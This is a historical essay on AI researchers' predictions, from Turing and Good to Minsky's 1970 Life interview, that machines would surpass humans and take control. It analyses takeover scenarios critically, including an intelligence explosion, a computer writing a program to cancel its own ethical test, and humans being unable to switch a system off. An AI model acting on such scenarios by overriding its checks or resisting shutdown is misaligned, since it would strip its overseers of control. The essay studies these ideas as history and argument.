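# AI researchers' public predictions in the 1970s that machines would surpass and displace humans

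## What had been said about machines overtaking humans before 1970

Artificial intelligence (AI) research tries to get computers to do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. In the 1970s, several leading AI researchers told the public that machines would overtake human intelligence, and some added that machines might then take control from humans or replace them. The best-known examples are remarks that *Life* magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970, essays that Hans Moravec wrote between 1976 and 1979, and comments by Edward Fredkin in Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of the field. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum criticized such claims in 1976.

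Little of what AI researchers predicted in the 1970s about machines overtaking humans was new. Mathematicians and computer scientists had been making similar predictions since the early 1950s. A few of these had deadlines, and the first deadline had passed by 1970.

### The field in 1970

AI was a small field. John McCarthy coined its name in a 1955 proposal he wrote with Minsky and two others for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*. After the workshop, according to the historian Roberto Cordeschi, research was concentrated at three universities: Carnegie Mellon under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, MIT under Minsky, and Stanford, where McCarthy had moved. A fourth group, at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, was building a wheeled robot called Shakey.

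Most of the money came from the US Defense Department. According to Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012), the government made the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) its main funder of computer science in 1961. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 and left researchers largely free to choose their problems. That freedom was shrinking by the early 1970s, as the Vietnam War led politicians to question what the military was paying for.

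The main people in this history knew one another, or at least one another's laboratories. Minsky led AI research at MIT. Fredkin, a former Air Force pilot and computer entrepreneur, joined MIT in the late 1960s and later directed Project MAC, the Defense-funded computing project that MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory grew out of. Weizenbaum also taught at MIT and had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. Moravec came to McCarthy's Stanford laboratory as a graduate student in the early 1970s. McCorduck was a writer and a friend of several of the founders. She recalls walking in on Newell and his wife reading *The Lord of the Rings* aloud to each other in the chapter *Allen Newell* of her memoir *This Could Be Important*.

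The first of these programs, Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it attempted from Russell and Whitehead's treatise on mathematical logic, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. An IBM program played checkers well enough to beat the man who wrote it. Chess programs played like respectable amateurs. Other programs solved calculus exercises and arithmetic problems typed in English, and at Stanford a program called Dendral interpreted chemists' mass-spectrometry data.

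Tasks that involved seeing or touching the world were far harder. To give a computer a picture in the early 1960s, Brooks explains, a researcher had to photograph the scene, print the photograph, wrap the print around a drum and spin the drum past a single light sensor. In 1963 Larry Roberts showed in his MIT thesis that a program could recover the edges of wooden blocks from a carefully lit scene. Researchers took this result as justification for leaving out vision and typing in descriptions of blocks instead. They worked on planning, language and geometry inside this "blocks world", which remained the main test bed for decades.

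Brooks insists that nobody worked on blocks for their own sake and that nobody thought human-level intelligence was close. He is probably right about the first point. The second is harder to reconcile with the record, and he acknowledges in the same essay that the founders sometimes thought the goal "not so very far off".

### Three different claims

People who talk about machines "overtaking" or "taking over from" humans may be making any of three different claims.

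*Surpassing* means that machines become better than humans at most or all intellectual work. *Displacement* means that humans lose control over events, their economic role, or their existence to machines. *Succession* is the view that intelligent machines are humanity's rightful or natural heirs, so displacement need not be bad. This is a value judgment, which evidence about computers can't settle.

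None of the three claims follows from another without further argument. Machines might surpass us yet stay under our control, or escape it while remaining less intelligent than we are in most respects. Someone can also be quite sure that machines will displace humanity and regard this as the worst thing that could happen. The earlier writers held a wide range of these positions.

### Forecasts of ability: Simon and Newell

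On November 14, 1957, Simon gave the banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Newell, and they published it the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They distinguished two kinds of problem. People can state a well-structured problem in numbers and solve it by a known, workable procedure. In most problems that executives face, the goal is vague, the important factors are verbal, or no workable procedure exists. Computers had so far helped only with the first kind. Simon and Newell claimed that researchers now understood how people use rules of thumb (heuristics) to handle the second kind, and could program computers to do the same and to learn as they went.

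Simon then made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints along with much of the speech:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
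4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon closed with a larger claim, that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this last forecast. His ten-year limit applied only to the forecasts about chess, theorems, music and psychology. Strictly, he also predicted that machines would match the range of the human mind, not that they would surpass it.

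Simon warned his audience that successful programs of the kind he described were "still very few", but Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he was still heavily criticized by psychologists and by mathematicians such as Richard Bellman. The chess prediction had not come true by its 1967 deadline, and IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997.

By then Simon had made a broader forecast, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Two online sources differ on where this famous sentence appeared. AGIRecord, a list of AI forecasts, cites Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, which sets the deadline at 1985. *This week in The History of AI*, a web series, cites Simon's book *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960, which would make the deadline 1980, but the forecast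 was wrong by either date.

Simon expected the people whose work machines could do to get rich. He projected an average family income of $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after the turn of the century. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a review in which the economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at the figure and asked whether people would go on finding uses for ever more income. Simon appears in this exchange as an optimist about the economic side of displacement. The two men argued about demand and wages and did not discuss control.

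### Losing control: Turing and Wiener

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the digital computer in the 1930s, raised the question of whether machines would take control in two BBC talks in 1951. In one of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on the discussion program *The '51 Society*, he said that if thinking machines were possible, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had made a start. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control "at some stage", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

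Turing claimed that machines would surpass humans and then displace them, in the sense that humans would lose control. His only argument for the second step was the machines' superior ability. He was more guarded in the other talk, where he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, though he thought humans would still feel greatly humbled. He said the danger, if it came at all, would come within the next thousand years.

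Readers have never agreed on how seriously to take Turing. He was plainly enjoying himself when he assured intellectuals who feared for their jobs that they would have plenty to do, trying to understand what the machines were saying. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called the closing vision "comic-strip stuff", while other scholars read it as satire with a serious point. It is also unclear how seriously to take much of what researchers said in the 1970s.

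Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a December 1959 lecture, published in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he set out to refute the belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it and must therefore stay under its maker's control.

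Wiener's evidence was the checkers program. A simple version scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning version also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit what won. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, the program could beat its programmer with tactics he had not foreseen, using weights it had set itself.

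Wiener thought this unpredictability became dangerous when combined with speed. People may be able to understand what a machine is doing if they have time, but a fast machine may finish first. Being able to switch it off would not help them then, because they would not have known that they needed to. So he warned that if people start a process they cannot interrupt, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not a colorful imitation of it.

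He gave two examples. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he can't sell all the bottles. In the second, generals train a machine to conduct nuclear war by having it play war games, and it learns to win on points at the cost of national survival. The second example is much better, because a factory owner can see unsold bottles piling up, but nobody can train the war machine on real wars. Enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, so the outcome depends on whether the rules of the game match what the country actually wants.

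Wiener's main warning was that machines could displace people without surpassing them, the reverse of Simon's forecast. He said explicitly that a machine may outrun human beings at a task without exceeding their intelligence, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least". He did think the problem would get worse as machines improved, because people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and he observed that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He declined to forecast when machines would play master chess, though friends of his in the field thought it would take ten to twenty-five years.

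### Good's intelligence explosion

Unlike the others, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to think that machines would not stop at the human level. His first full sketch of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), suggested that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a human baby would take much more money, and going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

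*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) is the famous version of the argument that machines would overtake humans. According to an author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper originated in talks given in October 1962 and January 1963.

1. Call a machine *ultraintelligent* if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
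2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same again, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

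Good's text only implies the second sentence of step 3, but the argument needs it. The fourth step is the most open to attack. Even if each machine can improve on the last, the improvements might shrink with every round, so that the series levels off not far above where it began. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though in 1962 he had thought a ceiling on machine intelligence possible but unlikely.

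The argument also leaves open whether anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine, and describes only what would follow if someone did. Good separately judged it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century, a much looser date than 1978. Later writers often conflate the argument with the forecast, and some of them called the result the *singularity*.

In 1962 Good expected machines to cause unemployment, thought that human scientists might have to "take a back seat", and wanted a single machine under United Nations control to prevent conflict between rival machines. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 lecture in which Good also argued that people must give such machines the aim of serving humans, and acknowledged that the outcome might be either utopia or extermination.

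The 1965 paper contains a trace of the same worry. Good made step 5 conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. A book extract published by Gizmodo includes the full sentence, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* writings ends it before the condition, which makes Good sound more carefree than he was. It would be just as misleading to present him as sounding an alarm, because he also wanted the machine built soon. His paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

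### Succession before 1970

The third claim, that humanity might properly hand the world over to its machines, hardly appears in these earlier writings, although its vocabulary was old. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, reprinted in Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, Butler asked what sort of creature would be "man's next successor" as ruler of the earth, and answered that it would be the machine. But he called for a war to the death against machines. Turing and Wiener both took from him the idea that machines might come to dominate, and neither suggested that this would be all right. Good wanted ultraintelligent machines for the sake of human survival. Minsky had also written about intelligent machines during the 1960s, but Moravec and Fredkin were the researchers who argued for the third claim at length, in the second half of the 1970s.

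## The Life magazine article of November 1970

The picture magazine *Life* published Minsky's best-known prediction on November 20, 1970, in Brad Darrach's article *Shaky, the first electronic person*. The article described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and reported what Minsky and other researchers had told Darrach about the machines that would follow it.

Later writers mostly quote two sentences from the article. In one, Minsky expects a machine of average human intelligence within "three to eight years". In the other, he says computers might keep us as pets. The sentences come from different parts of a long argument, much of which Darrach supplied himself. Whether Minsky said these words is disputed.

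### The robot

The robot's builders spelled its name Shakey. Charles Rosen, who led the project, said they spent a month looking for a good name before one of them pointed out that the robot "shakes like hell and moves around", according to the Computer History Museum. The Defense Department paid for the work. The *New York Times* had already written about Shakey in April 1968, according to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*.

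Darrach opens with a demonstration in which a scientist types an order to push a block off a foot-high platform. The robot, which has wheels but no arm, rolls from room to room until it finds the platform, pushes a ramp against it, closes a gap at one corner, drives up and nudges the block over the edge. A computer in another room does the planning. SRI's researchers did get the robot to do this. The page *1967* on the website Cyberneticzoo has pictures of the task dated October 7, 1969.

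Darrach makes the machine sound like a person. He calls it "he", gives it an "ego", and gets gooseflesh when he realizes that it is "thinking the same thing I am thinking". He writes that the block task would tax a lively four-year-old. Two paragraphs later he introduces Minsky, and the comparison moves from a small child to an adult.

### Three to eight years

The article quotes Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there will be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Counting from publication, that is between late 1973 and late 1978. He says the machine will be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Those tasks require hands, language and some understanding of other people's intentions, while most AI programs of 1970 did one kind of task each.

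At that point, Minsky continues, the machine will "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed". It will reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers will be "incalculable". Darrach presents all of this as direct quotation. Minsky predicts here that machines will surpass humans, but he does not mention control until a paragraph later, when Darrach quotes him as saying that our limited minds "may not be able to control such immense mentalities".

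Darrach checked the forecast with other AI researchers, whom he does not name. Many thought the dates too hopeful. A common remark was "give us 15 years," roughly two to five times as long as the forecast, which would put the machine in 1985. By Darrach's account, they all agreed that the machine would come and that it could start a third industrial revolution and wipe out war and poverty.

Other parts of the article offer better evidence against the dates. Shakey's computer could handle about 100 words of written English, and Darrach describes computers as "still in nursery school" when it came to ordinary language. That fall Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said that he needed a full page of instructions just to explain that Mary, who had a little lamb, "didn't have it for lunch". The project was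 due to finish in late 1972, about a year before Minsky's earliest date for a machine that could read Shakespeare.

Darrach also reports that no program could yet browse through a book and learn from it as a person does. This limitation matters more than the vocabulary, because the second half of Minsky's forecast depends entirely on the machine educating itself. A machine is unlikely to educate itself to genius level in a few months if nobody knows how to make one learn from a page of text.

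Darrach cites the growth of computer memory as a reason for optimism. The largest standard computer on the market stored about 36 million bits, and manufacturers had already planned one that would store more than a trillion, nearly 28,000 times as many. He gives that figure as one estimate of the human brain's capacity, but concedes that the size of the hardware matters less than the programming.

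Darrach's evidence on programming comes from Stanford, where the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had grown tired of writing a new program for every problem in chemistry. They tried giving the computer general rules for writing its own programs. This worked well enough in chemistry that Lederberg, as Darrach paraphrases him, believed computers would do the same in any field in the reasonably near future. One early success in one science is weak evidence for that prediction, and even weaker evidence that a machine will be able to play office politics.

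### From dependence to loss of control

Darrach discusses the dangers later in the article. He mixes quotations from Minsky, paraphrases of him, the views of unnamed researchers and his own comments, so it helps to separate the claims by who makes them.

1. *Dependence.* In his own voice, Darrach writes that the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail, food distribution and the government bureaucracies would face breakdown if someone disconnected their computers.
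2. *Delegation.* Unnamed "Artificial Intelligence experts" believe that planners will gradually give computers nearly complete control of the economy. Darrach adds, again in his own voice, that efficiency, cost and speed may force the Defense Department to let machines plan strategy and tactics.
3. *No guarantee.* Nothing ensures that the machines will act in our interests unless we provide for it, which will be hard, since people cannot guarantee that even their own decisions serve their interests. Darrach is paraphrasing Minsky.
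4. *Override.* People could program a supercomputer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings. An autonomous computer could presumably write another program that cancels the test. Darrach attributes this to nobody.
5. *The spiral.* "The men at Project MAC", whom Darrach does not name, reason that a computer able to program a computer will soon lead to one that can design and build a far more intelligent computer, and so on without limit. He then quotes Minsky directly: "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." Darrach adds that future computers may be too complex for people to monitor.
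6. *No off switch.* Minsky explains, in direct quotation, why people could not simply unplug the system.
7. *Control first.* Minsky and Papert believe that researchers must solve the problem of control before anyone puts computers in charge of systems that society needs to survive. This is Darrach's paraphrase.
8. *Loss of control.* If a computer that ran the economy or the nuclear defenses ever rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation, Darrach writes, it could destroy the social order or humanity itself. He quotes Minsky on what would follow: "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back."

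Minsky's direct quotations cover the spiral getting out of control, the off switch and the final loss of control, while most of the steps in between come from Darrach or from people he does not name. The override is the hardest to attribute because it follows a paraphrase of Minsky without a break. It may be Minsky's idea, but Darrach doesn't say so. *Life*'s editors added to the confusion by putting "There need be no question of computer malice" in quotation marks as a page heading, although in the text those are Darrach's own words.

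The argument about the override is also weaker than it looks, because a computer that could cancel its ethical test would not necessarily do so. Darrach describes the override as creativity overcoming "external restraints", which assumes that the ethical instructions are separate from the machine's goals. A machine whose main goal was human welfare would have no obvious reason to cancel a test for human welfare. Darrach later supplies a possible reason when he imagines a computer that puts efficiency first. But then the problem is the goal that people gave the machine, much as it was in Wiener's bottle factory, and the machine's ability to rewrite its programs only makes the problem harder to correct.

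The spiral resembles Good's intelligence explosion but starts with a much less capable machine. Good began with a machine already better than people at designing machines. The Project MAC version begins with a computer that can write programs and moves "in fairly short order" to one that can design and build a superior computer. Those are different skills, and Darrach gives no reason to expect the second soon after the first. He also does not connect the spiral with Minsky's earlier forecast, in which a single machine becomes a genius by educating itself and designs no successor.

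Minsky's remark about pets ends this reasoning. If computers got control, he says, "we would survive at their sufferance", and then, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He is describing displacement in the sense of lost control. A few lines earlier, he and Papert insist that researchers solve the problem of control before computers take charge of anything vital, and the remark describes what might happen if they fail. *Life*'s editors also used the sentence about pets as a page heading, where it sounds much more like a forecast without that condition.

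### Why not switch it off?

Minsky gives two reasons why people could not just unplug a dangerous computer. The first is that if a country relies on it for defense or managing the whole economy, turning it off "is like cutting off its food supply". The second is that the Russians are only about three years behind in AI, so with the American system off "they would have us at their mercy".

Turing had thought of cutting the power as a way of keeping machines subservient. Wiener had answered, in effect, that people might not realize in time that they needed to. Minsky raises a different difficulty, which is that people may know something is wrong and be able to cut the power, but not dare to do it. This could happen even if the machine did not resist them or want anything.

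Minsky's argument assumes, without saying so, that the country has kept no other way of doing the computer's job, and this is its weakest point. A country that keeps a second system, or enough trained people to run things badly for a month, can switch off the first system and endure the disruption. Even if the country has no backup, Minsky has shown only that switching off the computer would do great harm. A famine is still the better choice if the alternative really is a machine that might destroy humanity.

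His argument is stronger if people are unsure how dangerous the system is. Officials may well wait if they know that switching it off would cause immediate disruption but can only guess at the danger of leaving it on. Waiting also gives them more time to become dependent on it.

Darrach offers no evidence for the breakdown he predicts in the United States. He also claims that disconnecting the computers would cause disorder "almost as severe" in the Soviet Union, which is hard to believe. The Soviet Union made about 800 computers in 1970 and the United States about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). Soviet machines broke down so often that the country must already have known how to get by without them, and new ones often stood idle for months because there was nobody to program them. Of about 1,220 installations that the agency could identify, 49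 percent were in scientific research organizations and only 14 percent in government administration, though the list probably missed much military use.

Some American generals wanted more automation. The Texas Observer (1969) quotes General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, as saying that the "automated battlefield" should be no more than ten years away. He had in mind sensors that would track the enemy, computers that would help evaluate the reports, and automated fire control. This falls far short of a computer that decides how to defend the country. Darrach's only argument for expecting that larger step is that competition and cost may force it.

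Minsky's estimate of the Soviet lag was plausible if he meant research. In a 1964 report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, the CIA had judged that Soviet progress on machine search, pattern recognition and learning compared favorably with American work. Soviet industry was much further behind. In 1971 the CIA judged Soviet computer design to be at least a generation behind. It thought that with Western equipment and know-how the Soviet Union might produce a computer suitable for economic data processing by 1975, but that it would be a copy of a machine American industry had mastered in 1964. The gap had not closed by 1985, when the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* put the American lead at between three and more than ten years, depending on the equipment.

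But the argument about switching off does not depend on the estimate. A Soviet Union with nuclear missiles could threaten an undefended United States whether its AI research was three years behind or thirty. The lag does affect whether the Americans could safely have built such systems slowly or not at all, since a long lag would have given them time.

Rivalry between countries does rule out switching the computer off briefly, but only if a country has handed its defense over to the computer entirely. A country might manage for a week without its economic planning computer, but a week without defenses could be fatal. If it kept a nuclear force under human command in reserve, it could switch the computer off and still deter an attack.

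The argument also does not depend on Minsky's short timetable. It would still apply if the machine arrived in 2078 rather than 1978. A later date arguably strengthens the argument, because a country's older methods would have longer to decay, though researchers would also have longer to solve the problem of control. The machine does not even need to match human intelligence, as Wiener had already pointed out.

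How fast machines improve after reaching human level matters more than when they reach it. If a machine goes from average to "incalculable" in a matter of months, people have very little time to notice a problem or rebuild the means to manage without it. One can therefore reject "three to eight years", as many of Minsky's colleagues did, and still take his point about the off switch seriously. Minsky and Papert's demand that control come first also makes sense, since a country is trapped only once it has handed over something it can't take back.

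### The other voices

Darrach gives the skeptics one paragraph. He writes that many computer scientists believed people who talked about computer autonomy were indulging in "cybernetic hoopla". He names none of them and dismisses most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware. Other experts doubted that circuits would ever reproduce the finer processes of the mind, but they expected autonomous computers and thought the social effects would be immense.

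This is hard to reconcile with his earlier report that everyone he asked expected a machine with the intelligence of an average person. The likely explanation is that he had asked people working on AI, who were more inclined than most to believe it could succeed.

He does name a philosopher on the other side, Peter Ossorio of the University of Colorado. Ossorio told him that free will is a feature of any system that does one thing after another and so has more options than it can use. Both people and computers are such systems. But a chess program also meets this definition, because it can play only one of its legal moves at a time. If autonomy means only this, it gives no reason to think that a computer will escape anyone's control.

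The named researchers were fairly relaxed about machines displacing human labor, and Minsky welcomed it. He said the machine had dehumanized man but "it could rehumanize him", which Darrach explains as freeing billions of people from routine jobs and tedious thinking. Simon, who had earlier forecast high family incomes, now worried that the "Puritan work ethic" might crumble too fast and that masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". Darrach doesn't quote either man on how people without jobs would be paid.

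Darrach also quotes Minsky as saying that he had warned the Pentagon, which funded most AI research, "again and again" that "we are getting into very dangerous country", and that the officials didn't seem to understand. Darrach gives no names or dates and no reply from the Pentagon. He also doesn't ask why Minsky kept doing the work with the Pentagon's money if he thought it was so dangerous.

Minsky is one of two researchers quoted by Darrach who come close to the idea that machines will succeed humans. Darrach asked him whether the human brain was outmoded and whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. "And why not?" Minsky replied, smiling, and added that the brain is "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat". This is a reason to think that a machine could do whatever a brain does, but not that replacing brains would be good, and Minsky doesn't claim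 that it would be.

The other was Ross Quillian, and Darrach ends the article with him. Quillian's *Semantic Memory* (1966) reported research supported by ARPA. Darrach, who describes him as "a nice warm guy with a house full of dogs and children", went to him hoping for some cheer. Quillian said he hoped that people and the "ultimate machines" could work together without conflict. If they could not, he said, people might have to choose sides, and he knew which he would choose: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise."

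Darrach plainly wants readers to think Quillian is siding with the machines, and Quillian may have meant that. Quillian said that being human would not by itself earn his loyalty, but this does not commit him to the machines' side. Humans are intelligent life too, so loyalty to intelligent life in general does not favor either side when two kinds of it are fighting. To choose a side, he would need a further principle, perhaps that the more intelligent side deserves to win, and Darrach does not quote him saying so.

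## Did Minsky say it?

Every remark that *Life* attributed to Minsky comes from his conversations with Darrach, who mentions no recording or witness. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. Writers who mention this denial usually cite two histories of the field, McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), and take it to refer to the sentence about "three to eight years".

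Neither man is an ideal witness. Minsky had good reason to disown a forecast that many colleagues thought wishful and that turned out to be wrong, and Darrach wanted a dramatic story. "Misquoted" could mean that Minsky said nothing of the kind, that he included an "if" that Darrach left out, or that he said it as a joke. Even a complete denial of the timetable would not cover the remarks about control and pets, which come from another part of the article.

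One can check Darrach's account against other evidence where it exists, and compare the quotations with what Minsky had published under his own name.

### How accurate was Darrach?

Darrach calls Alan Turing, the field's most famous founder, "Ronald Turing", and writes that he proved 33 years earlier that a computer, "like a brain", can process any kind of information. The date roughly fits Turing's paper on computable numbers, but the description is wrong. Turing showed that a single machine could carry out any calculation that any other such machine could, given the right instructions, but he proved nothing about brains.

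Almost anyone in AI would have caught the wrong name, so probably nobody in AI, including Minsky, read the text before *Life* published it. If so, Minsky had no chance to correct his quotations. Darrach also gives Minsky's age as 42, although Minsky had turned 43 in August 1970. Either this is another mistake or the interview took place some months before the article appeared.

Darrach's account of the ramp is much more accurate. According to the page *1967*, which has the photographs from October 1969, SRI's researchers told the robot to "PUSH THE BOX OFF THE PLATFORM". Darrach gives the same order with "block" for "box". The steps match too, so he did not invent the central event of his opening scene, which counts in his favor.

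Darrach writes that the robot set off down a corridor "at about four miles an hour", steering by the baseboards, while he and a scientist hurried to keep up. That speed, a brisk walk of nearly six feet a second, is hard to reconcile with the "limited ability to perceive and model its environment" that SRI claimed for the robot in its summary of the project, which Nils Nilsson edited in 1984.

In other descriptions, Shakey is less graceful. In a picture caption reproduced in *1967*, the robot tries to cross a single room full of obstacles. It follows a dead-end path, gropes forward, feels the obstacles with its "cat-whisker antennas" and eventually zigzags to the goal. Its computer draws a correct path, using the obstacles it has already met, only when someone asks it to show the way back. This task was different from the ramp, so both accounts can be true, but readers of *Life* would not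 have guessed that the robot ever blundered about like this.

Darrach exaggerates most about what the robot could do next. He reports that the project's leaders, Charles Rosen, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, said it was capable of "far more sophisticated routines". In the next sentence he writes, without attributing the claim to them, that with the right devices and some basic instructions Shakey could travel about the moon for months without direction from earth, drilling cores and laying plank bridges over crevices. The caption in *1967* reports a far weaker opinion from SRI's scientists, that machines *like* Shakey could *someday* explore places such as Mars.

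SRI's original proposal, dated December 22, 1965 and also reproduced there, helps explain the difference. The institute offered to take the "first steps" toward machines that could gather information in a hostile environment, a long-range goal it set for 1970 to 1980. The abilities the proposal listed as possible included conceiving and carrying out experiments to test the machine's own model of the world. These were aims for the coming decade, but Darrach wrote as if a few attachments would supply similar abilities.

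Darrach does the same with vision, writing that researchers could teach the robot to recognize a familiar face every time "merely by adding a few equations". Programs of the day had trouble even with the edges of wooden blocks. McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, reports that AI systems still mislabeled 28 percent of images in a standard comparison in 2010, forty years later, but less than 3 percent by 2016. Labeling images in general is a different task from recognizing one face, but the 2010 error rate gives some idea of how much "a few equations" understated the difficulty.

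Darrach also claimed more for existing computers than most of the field did. He writes that Shakey's computer "demonstrates that machines can think". Two years earlier, in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had quoted Oliver Selfridge of MIT as saying that even among people who believed computers *could* think, few except "a rabid fringe" held that they actually were thinking. Clarke expected the fringe to be right in the long run, but he accepted that existing programs sooner or later gave themselves away with irrelevant answers.

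But some of the exaggeration came from the laboratory. According to Darrach, a young SRI scientist introduced the robot as "the first electronic person", and Darrach looked for a twinkle in his eye and found none. Another SRI scientist told him about the prickling at the back of the neck that comes from "being hunted by an intelligent machine". According to a caption, the scientists called the robot "he" and had discussed making a female one. If these quotations are right, people in AI did talk to Darrach this way, and he was inclined to take deadpan remarks literally.

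SRI, where the robot was built, later cited the 1970 article's phrase "first electronic person" in its own history of Shakey as a sign that AI had caught the public's imagination. Stanford News' *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86* also recalls the label as part of the "media celebrity" that Shakey won in 1969 and 1970. Raphael gave a much drier account in a 1976 book summarized in *1967*, writing that the first version was complete by late 1969 and that by the end of 1971 the team had replaced practically everything except the vehicle. The robot gave its last public demonstration in the summer of 1973, a few months before the earliest date in Minsky's supposed forecast.

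Some of the errors that readers now see come from the transcription in *1967*, not from Darrach. The transcription gives the robot's computer 1 million bits of memory, while the scan of the magazine gives more than 7 million. It also changes "the computers" to "the computer" in Minsky's remark about computers getting control.

Darrach seems to have reported real events but described them as faster, smoother and closer to completion than they were. That is a reason to doubt the numbers and the certainty in his quotations more than their general subject, and it doesn't suggest that he made up whole conversations. But *Life* was careless with quotation marks, and its editors put them around one of Darrach's own sentences, so the exact words are unreliable.

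### The timetable

Before *Life* interviewed him, Minsky had given a much later date for AI. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a prediction from his 1967 textbook, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that puts the deadline between 1992 and 1997. The latest date in the *Life* forecast is 1978.

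The two forecasts also differ in what they predict. A field can have "substantially solved" a problem when it understands the principles, even if nobody has yet built a complete machine. In *Life*, Minsky predicts a complete machine that can, among other things, grease a car. The magazine therefore has him predicting more than he did in the book, and sooner.

In 1966 he had been more cautious still. Clarke's article in Playboy includes a passage by Minsky about machines that improve until they show what people call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. The passage comes from Minsky's article in *Scientific American*, which Clarke doesn't name. "It is hard to say how close we are to this threshold," Minsky wrote, though he was sure that the world would not be the same once machines had crossed it. Darrach has him giving a range of five years "with quiet certitude" in 1970. Minsky could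 have made up his mind by then, but neither his signed article nor the book would lead a reader to expect such a prediction.

On the other side, short timetables were not unusual in the field. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites Moravec's 1988 claim that when McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called a "then-plausible goal". That decade would have ended in 1973, the earliest year in the *Life* forecast. The claim is secondhand, since Moravec did not join the laboratory until the 1970s and was writing 25 years after the event. But he knew McCarthy and the laboratory well, and he evidently did not expect his readers to find the goal absurd for its time.

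Coefficient Giving suggests that some early researchers may have been optimistic because they thought a program good enough to solve chess would come close to solving intelligence in general. Darrach writes that Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, could already beat some gifted amateurs and would probably "master the masters" in four or five years, which means 1974 or 1975, inside Minsky's range. If people at MIT expected a chess master by then and thought chess was most of the problem, the *Life* forecast of three to eight years looks less strange. However, Darrach doesn't say who gave him the chess estimate, and Minsky's list of office politics, jokes and fights suggests that he, at least, did not equate intelligence with chess.

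Minsky was also known for making promises. Clarke remarks in Playboy that he can hardly wait for "Marvin Minsky's promised robot table-tennis player". Darrach, by his own account, took the timetable to other AI researchers, and many found it too hopeful but none doubted that it was Minsky's. This is decent evidence that Darrach had the timetable before he wrote the article, though the colleagues could only react to the version he gave them. Their own estimate of "15 years" is much closer to what Minsky had written in his book.

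The odd range of "from three to eight" years is further weak evidence for Darrach's account. A journalist inventing a forecast would probably choose a round number, such as five or ten years, and this range sounds more like something a person said while thinking aloud. But Minsky may have given the figure for a different claim, such as how long the work would take with funding for a much larger effort, or how long it would take to build a machine with some of the abilities on the list. Darrach's treatment of the moon robot shows that he could present a distant prospect as a near one without inventing anything outright.

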